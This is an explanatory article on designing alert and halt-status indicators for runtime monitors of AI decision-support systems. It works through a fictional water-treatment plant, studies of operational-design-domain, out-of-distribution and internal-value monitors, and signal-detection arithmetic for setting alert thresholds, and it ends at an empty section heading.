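# Design of alert and halt-status indicators in AI decision-support systems

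## What do alert and halt-status indicators tell an operator?

Alert and halt-status indicators on a control display show whether an AI system's advice is currently fit to use. In a decision-support system, an AI model recommends a course of action and a human operator decides whether to take it. A separate monitor runs alongside the model and checks its inputs, outputs or surroundings against fixed rules. These rules, called operating criteria, are conditions that must hold before the operator uses the AI's output. While every criterion holds, the status indicator shows normal operation. When a criterion is close to failing, the monitor raises an intermediate warning but leaves the advice on the screen. When a criterion fails, the monitor enters a critical state, and some systems then halt, withholding the AI's output until set conditions hold again.

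*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, a tool that recommends ways for power grid operators to prevent overloaded lines over the next 24 hours. The operators keep full control over what they do with its plans. Among the improvements the tool still needs, the framework lists an alert for when the AI recommends a remedial action nobody has seen before. Asia Business Daily, in *SK Ecoplant "AI Efficiently Manages Water Treatment Facilities and Incinerators"*, reported that the Korean firm's earlier AI only suggested settings to plant staff, while its newer AI chooses settings and carries them out. Halting the newer AI means handing over control of a plant, whereas halting an adviser only removes a recommendation from a screen, and the plant keeps running on the settings the operator last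 chose.

A normal indicator, such as a green light, means that the conditions the monitor checks hold, not that the advice is right. Engineers call the full set of conditions under which they intend an AI component to work its operational design domain (ODD). The idea comes from automated driving, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out why it transfers badly: people often choose machine learning precisely because nobody can write down the full operating conditions. The monitor therefore checks only the handful of conditions that somebody could write down.

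### Alerts about the world and alerts about the AI

Most alarms that operators know concern the world, such as a tank that is too hot or a pump that has stopped. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004), an analysis of how people respond to warnings, uses the example of a cockpit signal for ice in the carburetor, which can make an engine fail. An alert about the AI instead means that the advice on the screen falls outside the conditions the designers set for it, which can happen when nothing is wrong with the tank.

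An alert about the process and an alert about the AI call for different actions. If a tank is too hot, the operator cools it. If the AI is outside its criteria, the operator should leave the process alone and get the answer some other way. Either alert can occur without the other. When the process is in trouble but the AI is working well, an operator who mistakes the process alarm for a fault in the AI will stop using its advice when it is most useful.

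Most of the experimental evidence comes from alerts about conditions in the world. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* sets out to study alarm systems that warn staff in process industries, aviation and health care of critical events or departures from normal operation. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* surveys methods for reducing useless alarms, and these methods rely largely on measurements of the plant.

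Experiments on signals about the AI itself are fewer and newer. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, had 259 clinicians treat patients described in short written cases. For some clinicians, the system hid the predictions most likely to mislead and showed the message "the model defers to you" instead. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave participants an AI adviser for a series of personal finance decisions. In one group, the adviser gave no advice on some of the decisions. They write that little is known about how users respond to such systems.

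Neither experiment tested the kind of monitor described here. Jabbour and colleagues chose what to hide by looking up the true diagnoses, which no working monitor can do, and Wolczynski and colleagues withheld advice at random. So a good deal of what designers know about status indicators for AI comes from fire alarms and engine gauges, and it may not all apply. An operator who doubts an engine alarm can usually look at the gauge, but checking an alert about the AI requires judging whether its advice is wrong, and the operator may have wanted the AI because that judgment is hard.

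### One shift at a water-treatment plant

A fictional plant makes drinking water from a river. River water carries fine particles that will not settle on their own, so the plant adds a coagulant, a chemical that makes them clump together and sink. The right dose changes with the water. Staff traditionally find it with a jar test, in which they add different doses to several vessels of the same raw water and see which one clears best. *Innovative approaches to greywater micropollutant removal* describes the test as slow, expensive and prone to human error, and reports a model that predicts the dose from eight inputs, including flow, temperature, pH and turbidity (cloudiness, measured in units called NTU). Real plants already use such models. Slides by Shin (2025) on the Korean utility K-water show AI that updates its predictions every one to five minutes and sets the dosing rate itself.

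The fictional plant is more cautious. Every five minutes its AI recommends a dose and forecasts how cloudy the water will be when it leaves the settling basin. The operator reads the recommendation and sets the pump by hand. The monitor checks three criteria:

- Every sensor reading is less than 60 seconds old.
- Every input lies within the range that the model saw in training.
- The recent forecast error is below 10 percent. The monitor takes the gap between forecast and measured cloudiness, as a share of the measured value, and averages it over the last hour.

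Each of the monitor's criteria guards against an ordinary failure. *GVFs in the Real World* (2023), a study of machine prediction at a working drinking-water plant, describes the plant's data as noisy and often incomplete. A model also has little basis for predictions about water unlike the water in its training data. And a model that once fitted the plant can stop fitting it, a risk that CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* describes as models "drifting over time". The plant's designers have also chosen thresholds for the intermediate warning, such as 8 percent for forecast error.

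At 06:00 the river's turbidity is 12 NTU and the AI recommends 24 milligrams of coagulant per liter. Forecast error is 4 percent and the indicator shows normal. The operator sets the pump to 24 and turns to other work. Around 08:00 heavy rain upstream reaches the intake and turbidity rises to 35 NTU, well within the model's training range. But the rain has also washed in organic matter that the model handles poorly, so its recommended doses are too low. The display does not change yet, because the water takes about two hours to cross the settling basin and the monitor can only score a forecast once the water comes out.

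At 10:40 forecast error passes 8 percent. The intermediate warning comes on beside the current recommendation of 38 milligrams and shows the criterion's name and value. The operator keeps dosing at 38 and asks the laboratory for a jar test. At 11:25 the error reaches 10.2 percent and the monitor enters the critical state. At this plant a failed criterion of this kind also triggers a halt, so a notice that the system is withholding advice replaces the recommended dose. Five minutes later the laboratory reports 46 milligrams, and the operator sets the pump to 46.

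The treated water was fine throughout. Its turbidity leaving the basin was 0.56 NTU at worst, and *Some Hardware and Instrumentation Aspects of the Development of an Automation System*, citing the World Health Organization, reports that water looks crystal clear below 1 NTU and cloudy at 4 NTU. No alert about the water sounded, and none should have. The indicator showed that the AI's recent forecasts had been off by more than the plant accepts, but it could not show what the dose should be, which is why the jar test mattered.

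### Hits, misses and the words for them

A recommended dose is unsound here if it differs from the jar-test dose by more than 10 percent. The monitor is meant to catch unsound doses, though it never measures this difference directly. One of four possible outcomes is a hit, such as the alert at 11:25, when the monitor alerted and the advice was unsound. Another is a correct silence, as in the quiet early morning, which the research literature usually calls a correct rejection. A third is a miss. For example, a dirty pH sensor could send readings that are up to date and plausible but wrong. All three criteria would hold, and the operator would see a green light next to an unsound dose.

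The fourth outcome is a false alert. That afternoon, with the AI's advice back on the screen, a network fault delays one turbidity reading until it is 75 seconds old. The monitor enters the critical state, although the river has barely changed and the dose is still sound. The monitor measured the reading's age correctly, but the alert is false as a sign of unsound advice, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to drop that advice. Most false alerts from rule-based monitors will be of this sort, because checking a clock is easy and the assumption that an old reading means a bad dose is less reliable.

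How often each outcome occurs depends partly on the threshold, the value at which designers set the monitor to change state. With an error limit of 5 percent, the monitor catches more unsound doses than it would with a higher limit, but it also interrupts the operator over more sound ones.

An experiment in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) illustrates the trade-off between false alarms and missed failures. Students steered a target with a joystick while an aid monitored a gauge and was meant to alert them when the needle left its safe range, which happened in 40 of 80 trials. One version of the aid alerted on all 40 failures but also on 32 of the 40 normal trials. Another never alerted on a normal trial but caught only 8 of the 40 failures. Both versions were right on 48 of the 80 trials.

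The two versions of the aid differed greatly in how far the students could rely on an alert or on silence. The predictive value of an alert, meaning the share of alerts that are correct, was 56 percent (40 out of 72) for the version that alerted freely and 100 percent for the version that seldom alerted. When silent, the version that alerted freely was always right, while the other was right 56 percent of the time.

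Predictive value also depends on the base rate, which is how often the condition is present. Dixon and colleagues set it at one trial in two, far higher than most plants would tolerate. Suppose the needle left its range in only one trial in a hundred and the freely alerting aid read the gauge as well as before. It would catch that one and sound on about 79 of the 99 normal trials, so roughly one alert in 80 would be correct.

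Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures that underlying ability to separate true events from normal conditions. Picture the forecast errors the monitor records when doses are sound, spread around one average, and those it records when doses are unsound, spread around a higher one. If the two spreads overlap heavily, no threshold will divide them well. d′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. To estimate it, one converts the hit rate and the false-alert rate into positions on the standard bell curve and subtracts the second from the first:

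d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alert rate)

A d′ of 0 means that the detector alerts equally often whether or not anything is wrong. Both imperfect aids have a d′ of about 1.4 if each perfect score is replaced with half an error, the correction that Dixon and colleagues applied to their participants' results. The aids distinguished problems from normal readings equally well and differed only in threshold. A designer can change the threshold in a minute, whereas raising d′ requires a better sensor or a better criterion.

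### Compliance, reliance, and reliance on the AI

Operators can respond both to an alert (compliance) and to its absence (reliance). Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, suggested from a simulated production task that these might be separate dimensions of trust, and his 2004 analysis built on the distinction. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, favor the two terms because they describe observable behavior and require no guess about what the person feels.

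Alert compliance means acting on an alert, as the operator did by ordering a jar test at 10:40. Alert reliance means taking the absence of an alert as a sign that all is well. The same operator did this from 06:00 to 10:40 by not comparing the forecasts with the measurements. Dixon and colleagues measured compliance by how students responded to alerts, and reliance by how well they steered when there was no alert, since a student who keeps glancing at the gauge steers worse. The aid with many false alerts reduced both compliance and reliance, while the aid with many misses appeared to reduce only reliance, so the two behaviors are distinct but not independent.

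AI decision support adds another behavior that is also called reliance, which causes confusion. Reliance on the AI means using its output in one's own decision, as the operator did by setting the pump to 24. *Engaging with AI* (2025) measures it by comparing how far people follow suggestions when the AI is correct and when it is wrong. Following bad suggestions counts as over-reliance, and ignoring good ones counts as under-reliance. This kind of reliance doesn't arise in most alarm experiments, because the alarm is the only aid.

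| What the operator does | Behavior |
|---|---|
| Orders a jar test when the warning comes on | Alert compliance |
| Skips checks on the AI because the indicator is green | Alert reliance |
| Sets the pump to the recommended dose | Reliance on the AI |

These can occur in almost any combination. At 10:45 the operator was complying with the warning and still relying on the AI, which is a sensible way to treat an intermediate warning. A colleague with thirty years at the plant might trust the green light completely and still set the dose from experience. Another might copy every dose without ever looking at the indicator. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review, uses "reliance" differently, describing it as a passive form of compliance in which the user lets the automation run as long as no alert sounds. A finding that some alert design "increases reliance" therefore needs to be checked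 for which meaning it uses before anyone applies it to an AI adviser. Separate experiments study how status signals change people's use of AI advice.

### Why a critical state is not a halt

The critical state is a finding about a criterion, while a halt is an action the system takes on the operator's screen. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) describes an architecture by Colwell and colleagues that makes the same distinction for automated vehicles. One component determines whether the vehicle is operating within specification, and a separate supervisor uses that result to select what the vehicle does next, such as an emergency maneuver.

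The water plant's display also needs to show the state of the criteria separately from the availability of the advice, because an empty panel alone conveys neither. A forecast error above 10 percent is direct evidence that the model is getting this water wrong, so withholding its doses is reasonable. A turbidity reading that is 75 seconds old also fails its criterion, but a river does not change much in the 15 seconds past the limit, and the operator might be better off seeing the dose with a critical mark on it. A rule that blanks the screen on every breach would treat the two cases alike. Advice can also be missing while every criterion holds, for instance when technicians take the model offline for an update.

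A halt can also lead operators to decide differently than they would without AI. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians working alone chose the right treatment 62 percent of the time. That fell to 50 percent when they saw wrong predictions, and hiding those predictions recovered part of the loss. But clinicians who saw a notice that the model had deferred to them left more patients who needed treatment untreated than clinicians working without AI. This happened even though they had to tick a box beforehand confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". At the water plant, the equivalent mistake would be to take a blank dose panel as a sign that the dose needs no change.

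## Which operating criteria can a monitor check, and what does it miss?

On the rainy morning at the fictional plant, two of the monitor's three criteria were met throughout. Only the third, forecast error, revealed the problem, more than two and a half hours after the rain reached the intake. The criteria a designer chooses determine which failures an operator is alerted to and how late.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario and colleagues sort monitors by the threat each one guards against. Some apply rules about operating conditions, others test whether an input resembles the training data, and others look for signs that the model is failing on the input it has just processed. Research on all three kinds concerns alerts about the AI itself, but researchers score the monitors on recorded images and sensor data and do not measure what operators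 do with the alerts.

### Rules on operating conditions

A monitor can check a rule that sets limits on a quantity a sensor can measure. The limits come from the operational design domain (ODD). In its 2024 guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines an ODD by the range of each parameter, the distribution of values within that range, and the dependencies between parameters, where the permitted range of one shifts with the value of another.

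EASA distinguishes a component's ODD from the operational domain, the conditions in which the whole system works. The ODD can be much narrower. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, describe a German Aerospace Center drone that may fly at any height up to 100 meters, but its camera-based person detector has an ODD of only 20 to 50 meters.

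*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with simple rules for checking its operating criteria. Helicopters have no sensor for their own weight, so the usual figure is a deliberately pessimistic sum of the empty weight, crew, fuel and load. The model, by Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, instead estimates the weight at takeoff from 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, over 25 time steps at two steps a second. Each parameter has a lower and an upper bound. Rules compare the inputs with these bounds, and the component outputs the weight with a validity flag, which is true if the inputs are within the operational design domain (ODD) and false if they are not. The bounds can be narrower than what the sensors can measure, because the training data are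 thin in some regions and the model performs badly in others.

Engineers can test rules like these thoroughly. Fourteen parameters have 28 bounds, and engineers can test each bound by entering one value just inside it and one just outside it and checking whether the flag changes. Dario and colleagues note that monitors built on predefined rules can be verified and certified. The helicopter system will also have a separate detector that learns from unlabeled data what normal inputs look like. The team follows a draft industry standard, ED-324, which does not yet cover that kind of learning.

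Rules are also easy to explain to an operator. A message such as "altitude 62 meters, limit 50" lets the pilot check the reading against the altimeter and see what would clear the alert.

But a true validity flag covers only the inputs, not the output. Valot and colleagues require the model's average error on test data to stay below 3 percent of the helicopter's maximum takeoff weight, which is 90 kilograms for a machine with a 3,000-kilogram limit. A model that was off by 60 kilograms nine times in ten and by 300 kilograms the tenth time would have an average error of 84 kilograms, and the flag would be true every time. They also set a requirement for how much of the variation in weight the model explains, which makes large errors less likely but does not rule them out.

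EASA has names for some of the bad cases that pass every rule. An inlier is a wrong value that falls within the limits, such as a temperature recorded in Fahrenheit when the system uses Celsius. A novelty satisfies every parameter in the ODD, but would have fallen outside it if the designers had included one more. The storm at the water plant was a novelty because the ODD had no parameter for organic matter.

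Limits on single parameters are easier to define than the relations between parameters. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, point out that these relations, such as how an aircraft's landing speed depends on the weather, can be almost impossible to define beforehand. Dividing each of the helicopter's 14 parameters into ten bands would also give a hundred trillion combinations, and flight records could cover only a tiny fraction of them. Yet Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, interpret EASA's guidance as requiring proof that the ODD contains no critical gaps.

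Christensen and colleagues propose deriving the ODD from recorded operating data instead. Each recorded condition gets a bell-shaped score, αᵢ(x), which is 1 at that condition and falls toward 0 with distance from it. For a new condition x, they combine the scores:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

Suppose a new condition scores 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 against its three nearest recorded neighbors and practically 0 against the rest. Its combined score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.73, and it counts as inside the ODD if that reaches a threshold. Designers set the threshold according to how many legitimate conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake. The boundary then follows undocumented relations between parameters, and the same data always give the same boundary. However, the operator gets a worse explanation, since a score of 0.31 doesn't show which parameter is at fault.

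### Inputs unlike the training data

A photograph has millions of pixel values and no obvious parameters to set limits on. An out-of-distribution test reduces each input to a few numbers and compares them with the corresponding numbers for the training data.

Dario and colleagues borrowed their version from the German Aerospace Center team. They computed four properties of every training image: brightness, saturation, entropy (which falls when contrast is low) and the amount of edges. They then fitted a curve to the spread of each property and chose a cut-off, for example at the most extreme 1 percent. In operation, the monitor rejects a new image if any of its four properties lies beyond the cut-off. Each added property raises the chance of a false alert.

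Checking the numbers one at a time misses odd combinations. In many rivers flow and turbidity rise together, so cloudy water at low flow is suspicious even if neither reading is unusual alone. Torens and colleagues handle this with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the average after allowing for correlations. For two parameters with correlation ρ, whose readings lie z₁ and z₂ standard deviations from their averages, the distance D is given by:

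D² = (z₁² + z₂² − 2ρz₁z₂) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose flow and turbidity have a correlation of 0.8. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, their Mahalanobis distance, D, is about 1.6. If turbidity is 1.5 above and flow is 1.5 below, D is about 4.7. A cut-off of 3 would flag only the second case, cloudy water at low flow, although each reading is 1.5 standard deviations from its average in both cases.

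Designers can also find the limits by experiment. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, worked on an AI that gives a preliminary verdict on car-axle welds at Renault, for a human inspector who classifies them. This case is the closest of these to decision support. They changed the brightness of weld photographs step by step and set the limit at the brightness where the AI's accuracy dropped sharply. They did the same for blur.

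LNE, a French testing laboratory, then checked the two rules on 11,000 images. The rules caught between 90 and 100 percent of the images with medium or heavy distortion, depending on the type, and between 68 and 79 percent of their alerts were for images that really were distorted. The test did not measure whether the AI had misjudged the weld, so the share of alerts that marked bad advice could be much lower. That share would fall further in a factory where blurred photographs are rare.

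A model can handle an unusual input correctly and fail on one that looks ordinary. Dario and colleagues therefore treat errors on familiar data as a separate threat that tests on inputs are not meant to catch.

### Signs that the model itself is failing

The remaining kind of check, called out-of-model-scope monitoring, runs after the model has processed the input. The simplest version rejects an output when the model's own confidence score is low, so it misses confident errors, which neural networks often make. Another version runs several models and treats disagreement among them as a warning. A third checks outputs for consistency, such as by flagging a runway that appears in one video frame and vanishes in the next.

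Dario and colleagues used a monitor that checks the model's internal values. They ran the training images through the model, recorded the last-layer values for each image it answered correctly, and sorted them into groups. Each group defines a box that spans its lowest to highest values. When a new image produces values outside the boxes, the monitor rejects the model's answer. The check is fast and needs no retraining, but an operator can't act on a message that a value has left its box.

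The water plant's forecast-error criterion also uses the model's output, and it checks the model with an ordinary rule that compares a forecast with a measurement. This comparison is better evidence than any internal signal, but the measurement arrives two hours late. Kaakai and Raffi call this near-past monitoring and propose combining it with checks on the present and on where the output is heading. Their published results cover only the checks on the present.

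### What three monitors caught on runway images

Dario and colleagues tried all three kinds on a camera system that locates the runway during a landing. The ODD was roughly a cone of airspace in front of the runway, from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles out, with limits on the approach path and on the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw. It also required clear daylight, but the monitor could not check that because the image records held no weather data. Once the team had a written ODD, they found that only 64 percent of the 12,212 available training images were inside it and discarded the rest.

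The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the model had not met in training. An image counted as an error if the model missed the runway, outlined it too loosely or marked something else. Without a monitor, the model made an error on 20.2 percent of the images, or about 447. The team scored each monitor on three measures, all of them shares of the whole image set:

- Safety gain is the share on which the model was wrong and the monitor rejected the image.
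- Residual hazard is the share on which the model was wrong and the monitor accepted the image.
- Availability cost is the share on which the model was right and the monitor rejected the image anyway.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Rejections that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – |
| ODD rules | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| Out-of-distribution test | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
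| Internal-value test | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

The last column is safety gain divided by all rejections. Together, the three monitors caught roughly half of the model's errors (0.097 of a possible 0.202). To do so, they rejected 0.408 of all images (0.097 plus 0.311), and only 24 percent of those rejections were justified. Random rejections would have been justified 20 percent of the time, because the model was wrong on 20 percent of images.

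The monitors accepted 59.2 percent of the images, and the model was wrong on 17.7 percent of those, compared with 20.2 percent with no monitor. A green light would therefore have given a pilot only slightly more reason to trust the system. The three monitors together had a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.23, whereas the two gauge aids that Dixon and colleagues gave their students had about 1.4.

Most of that small improvement came from the internal-value test. Used alone, it rejected 10.6 percent of the images, and the error rate on the rest was 18.1 percent. Adding the other two monitors lowered the error rate by less than half a percentage point but nearly quadrupled the number of rejected images.

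These numbers come from a small model, strict scoring and simple monitors that the team chose to illustrate the categories, so better tests should get better results. The ODD rules also applied their own criteria correctly when they rejected inputs, because the aircraft was outside the cone, even though the model happened to handle those inputs. Still, Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability they achieved is too low for deployment in safety-critical systems.

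They then degraded the same images with excess brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise, at three strengths each. The aircraft's recorded position did not change, so the ODD rules had nothing to detect and the team left them out. With the strongest noise, the model failed on 81.6 percent of the images. The out-of-distribution test caught all of these failures, but it rejected every image, including the 18.4 percent that the model got right (an availability cost of 0.184). In the heaviest fog the model was still right on 71 percent of the images, and the test rejected 95 percent of them.

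Dario and colleagues accept such rejection rates because these corruptions are rare in practice. That is a fair defense for a damaged lens, but a weaker one for unusual conditions that recur every year, such as spring floods at a riverside plant.

The out-of-distribution test also missed some damage. With frosted blur of medium strength, the model failed on 38.6 percent of the images, and the test caught only 6 percentage points of that. The internal-value test, the best of the three on clean images, did worst on noisy ones. Under the strongest noise, the model failed on 81.6 percent of the images, and the test caught 4.7 points of that. The test depends on values from inside the model, which the noise also disturbs. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out strange inputs first and using the internal-value test on what remains.

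### A flight test of ODD rules

Torens and colleagues got a much better result from ODD rules. They used a drone to represent an air taxi that must not land if people are on the landing site, and mannequins to represent the people. The ODD limited altitude to between 20 and 50 meters, speed to 10 meters per second and camera tilt to 10 degrees. In October 2022 the team made twelve flights over an airfield in Cochstedt, Germany. Several deliberately broke those limits by flying at 10 or 80 meters, at 15 meters per second, or with the camera tilted 45 degrees.

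The flights produced 6,993 images, and the team labeled a random 587 by hand. On the labeled images, 74 percent of the model's detections were real (its precision), and it found 51 percent of the mannequins (its recall). On those inside the ODD, precision rose to 96 percent and recall to 87 percent. The rules separated good conditions from bad ones, but the model still missed 13 percent of the mannequins in images that met every rule.

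In the runway study, by contrast, the model's error rate was 19.6 percent inside the ODD and 22.4 percent outside it, so the limits had little to do with where the model failed. One likely reason the two studies differ is how far past the limits they tested. The drone team deliberately flew out to 80 meters, where a person covers far fewer pixels than at 50. Operators who drift slightly past a limit will probably see something closer to the runway result. Torens and colleagues also don't report the loss of availability, so their test doesn't show how many good detections the rules would have discarded.

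On the last flight the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. The drone flew at 40 meters and 5 meters per second with the camera pointing straight down, all within limits. Brightness, saturation and entropy were much the same as on other flights. Only the amount of edges in the image revealed the blur, never exceeding 0.01 with the tape on and never falling below 0.1 in the comparison flights. Without the edge check, all the checks would have passed.

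### Rules for advisers built on language models

The monitors above check measurements or images. An adviser built on a large language model, which generates text, takes its questions as free text. Designers cannot set limits on a sentence as they can on an altitude, so it is more practical to apply rules to the model's output. EASA's AI roadmap includes such models, but its 2024 guidance does not cover them yet.

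Suppose the water plant adds an adviser that reads the operating manuals and laboratory reports and answers questions about dosing. Its monitor could apply three rules. Each answer must give a number, a unit and a source in fixed fields. The dose must be between 10 and 60 milligrams per liter. The source must be a document in the plant's library, and the quoted passage must appear in that document. A program can check all three without judging the chemistry, and an operator can understand any of the resulting alerts.

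The range rule catches a slipped decimal point that turns 38 into 380, and the source rule catches an invented manual. But on the morning of the storm, an answer of 38 milligrams with a genuine quotation from the manual's chapter on normal operation would have passed all three rules, although the jar test gave 46. The source rule checks only that the passage exists, not that it applies to that day's water. The format rule can also reduce availability, because it would reject a sound dose if the adviser put "about 46" in the number field.

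A tighter range can stop correct doses as well as unsound ones. If the plant required the dose to stay within 20 percent of the last jar test, and that test had given 24 milligrams, the rule would have allowed about 19 to 29. It would have stopped the unsound 38, but also the correct 46 on the one morning when the right dose had nearly doubled.

Dario and colleagues describe consistency checks on outputs as specific to each application and dependent on expert knowledge. The same is true of these rules, because a chemist has to decide what dose is plausible for a given water. The runway, weld and drone experiments all tested image models, so their error rates do not apply to text. A plant that wants to know how much its rules reduce availability would have to run them on its own adviser's past answers and compare the rejected doses with jar tests.

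## Where should an alert threshold be set?

The water plant withholds its AI's advice when the average forecast error passes 10 percent, but its designers could have chosen 6 or 14. Signal detection theory gives a rule for choosing the threshold. To apply it, designers need the monitor's readings, and they need to know how often doses are unsound and how serious a miss and a false alert would each be.

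### The cost-minimizing rule

Take a single criterion with a single threshold. The monitor has just computed a forecast error, x. If it stays silent and the dose is unsound, the plant bears the cost of a miss. If it alerts and the dose is sound, the plant bears the cost of a false alert. Alerting is the cheaper choice on average whenever

P(unsound | x) × cost of a miss > P(sound | x) × cost of a false alert

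where P(unsound | x) is the probability that the dose is unsound, given an error of x. By Bayes' rule, this probability is proportional to the base rate p times f₁(x), which is how common an error of x is among unsound doses. In the same way, P(sound | x) is proportional to (1 − p) times f₀(x), how common that error is among sound doses. Substituting both and rearranging gives

f₁(x) / f₀(x) > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alert / cost of a miss)

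The left side is the evidence ratio, which is how many times more typical the reading is of unsound doses than of sound ones. The right side doesn't depend on the reading, so designers can calculate it in advance. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) credits the rule to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954. The paper's version also counts the benefits of correct decisions. The cost of a miss is then everything the plant loses by missing an unsound dose instead of catching it, and the cost of a false alert is everything it loses by alerting over a sound dose instead of staying silent.

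Suppose one dose in a thousand is unsound and a miss does 500 times as much harm as a false alert. The threshold is then the odds that a dose is sound, 999 to 1, divided by 500, or about 2. The monitor should therefore alert once an unsound dose is twice as likely as a sound one to produce the reading. At that point the chance that the dose is unsound is only about 1 in 500, but because a miss is 500 times as harmful, alerting and not alerting do the same harm on average.

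To turn the ratio into a forecast error, designers need to know how errors are distributed when doses are sound and when they are unsound. If errors average 4 percent for sound doses and 10 percent for unsound ones, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points (a d′ of 3), the evidence ratio is 1 at the midpoint, 7 percent, and rises with the error.

| Base rate | Cost of a miss, in false alerts | Evidence ratio needed | Best error limit |
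|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 999 | 11.6% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 20 | 9.0% |
| 0.1% | 500 | 2 | 7.5% |
| 1% | 500 | 0.2 | 5.9% |

The calculation also works in reverse. At the plant's actual limit of 10 percent, the evidence ratio is about 90. With a base rate of 0.1 percent, that limit is the best choice only if a miss is about 11 times as bad as a false alert. Swets and colleagues point out that any threshold implies such a ratio, whether or not anyone chose it. Writing the ratio down lets a chemist see that 11 is far too low.

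Someone still has to judge how much harm each kind of error does. CREATE's *Scurich SDT project Final Report* (2022), a University of Southern California study of aviation security, calls the acceptable trade-off between the two errors an inherently subjective value judgment. In medicine, both harms can at least be measured in the same unit. A National Academies example on disease screening uses years of life, with 0.05 years lost to a false positive and 0.5 years at stake when the disease is present. At a prevalence of 10 percent, the required ratio is 0.9. A water plant has to compare harms of different kinds, half an hour of a laboratory technician's time for a false alarm and cloudy water in the mains for a miss.

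Staff may need to agree only on a range for the relative cost of errors. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) recommends judging classifiers only across the thresholds that are plausible for the decision at hand. If the plant's staff can agree only that a miss costs between 200 and 1,000 times as much as a false alert, the best limit lies between 8.1 and 7.0 percent. This fivefold range moves the limit by only about one percentage point because the limit depends on the logarithm of the cost ratio.

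The base rate can vary by much more than that. Swets and colleagues describe HIV blood tests whose makers set the thresholds when laboratories used them to screen donated blood. The thresholds stayed the same when doctors began using the tests for diagnosis, in groups with estimated infection rates from 30 to 45,000 per 100,000 people. If all errors were equally bad, the required evidence ratio would fall from about 3,000 to nearly 1 as the infection rate rose across these groups.

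A river plant faces a smaller version of this problem every year, since unsound doses are more likely during storms than in dry weather. If 5 percent of doses were unsound during storms, and a miss was still as bad as 500 false alerts, the best error limit would drop to 4.8 percent and the monitor would alert on a third of the sound doses. With that many false alerts, the operator might as well order jar tests on a schedule until the river settles.

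### How often an alert is right

An alert's predictive value follows from the base rate p, the hit rate H and the false-alert rate F:

predictive value = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

A good monitor might catch 95 percent of unsound doses and alert on only 1 percent of sound ones. If 0.1 percent of doses are unsound, 100,000 checks will include 100 unsound doses, and the monitor will catch 95 of them. It will also alert on 999 of the 99,900 sound doses, so only 95 of its 1,094 alerts will be correct.

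| Base rate | Correct alerts per 100,000 checks | False alerts per 100,000 checks | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 1% | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 5% | 4,750 | 950 | 83% |
| 50% | 47,500 | 500 | 99% |

The monitor is the same in every row. To make half of its alerts correct at a base rate of 0.1 percent, the designers would have to cut the false-alert rate from 1 percent to less than 0.1 percent without losing any hits.

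The same arithmetic applies to real detectors. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, warn that collisions are so rare that only a small share of a car's collision alarms will be real, even when the sensors are good. Swets and colleagues cite an estimate for a plastic-explosives detector that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) considered for luggage. The detector would have caught 95 percent of bombs and falsely flagged 5 percent of other bags, producing 5 million false alerts for each correct one. Those figures imply that about one bag in 95 million contains a bomb.

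*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) suggests that operators learn an alarm's predictive value from experience, but not its hit rate or false-alert rate. If so, operators can judge a monitor to be poor even if it did very well in testing.

A threshold can be optimal and still produce mostly false alerts. With the limit of 7.5 percent from the earlier example, the monitor catches 90 percent of unsound doses and alerts on 4.2 percent of sound ones. If it makes one independent check an hour, the operator gets about one false alert a day and one correct alert every six or seven weeks, so only about one alert in 47 is correct. The rule still selects this limit because it gives every false alert the same small penalty, however many there are.

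### False alerts across several criteria

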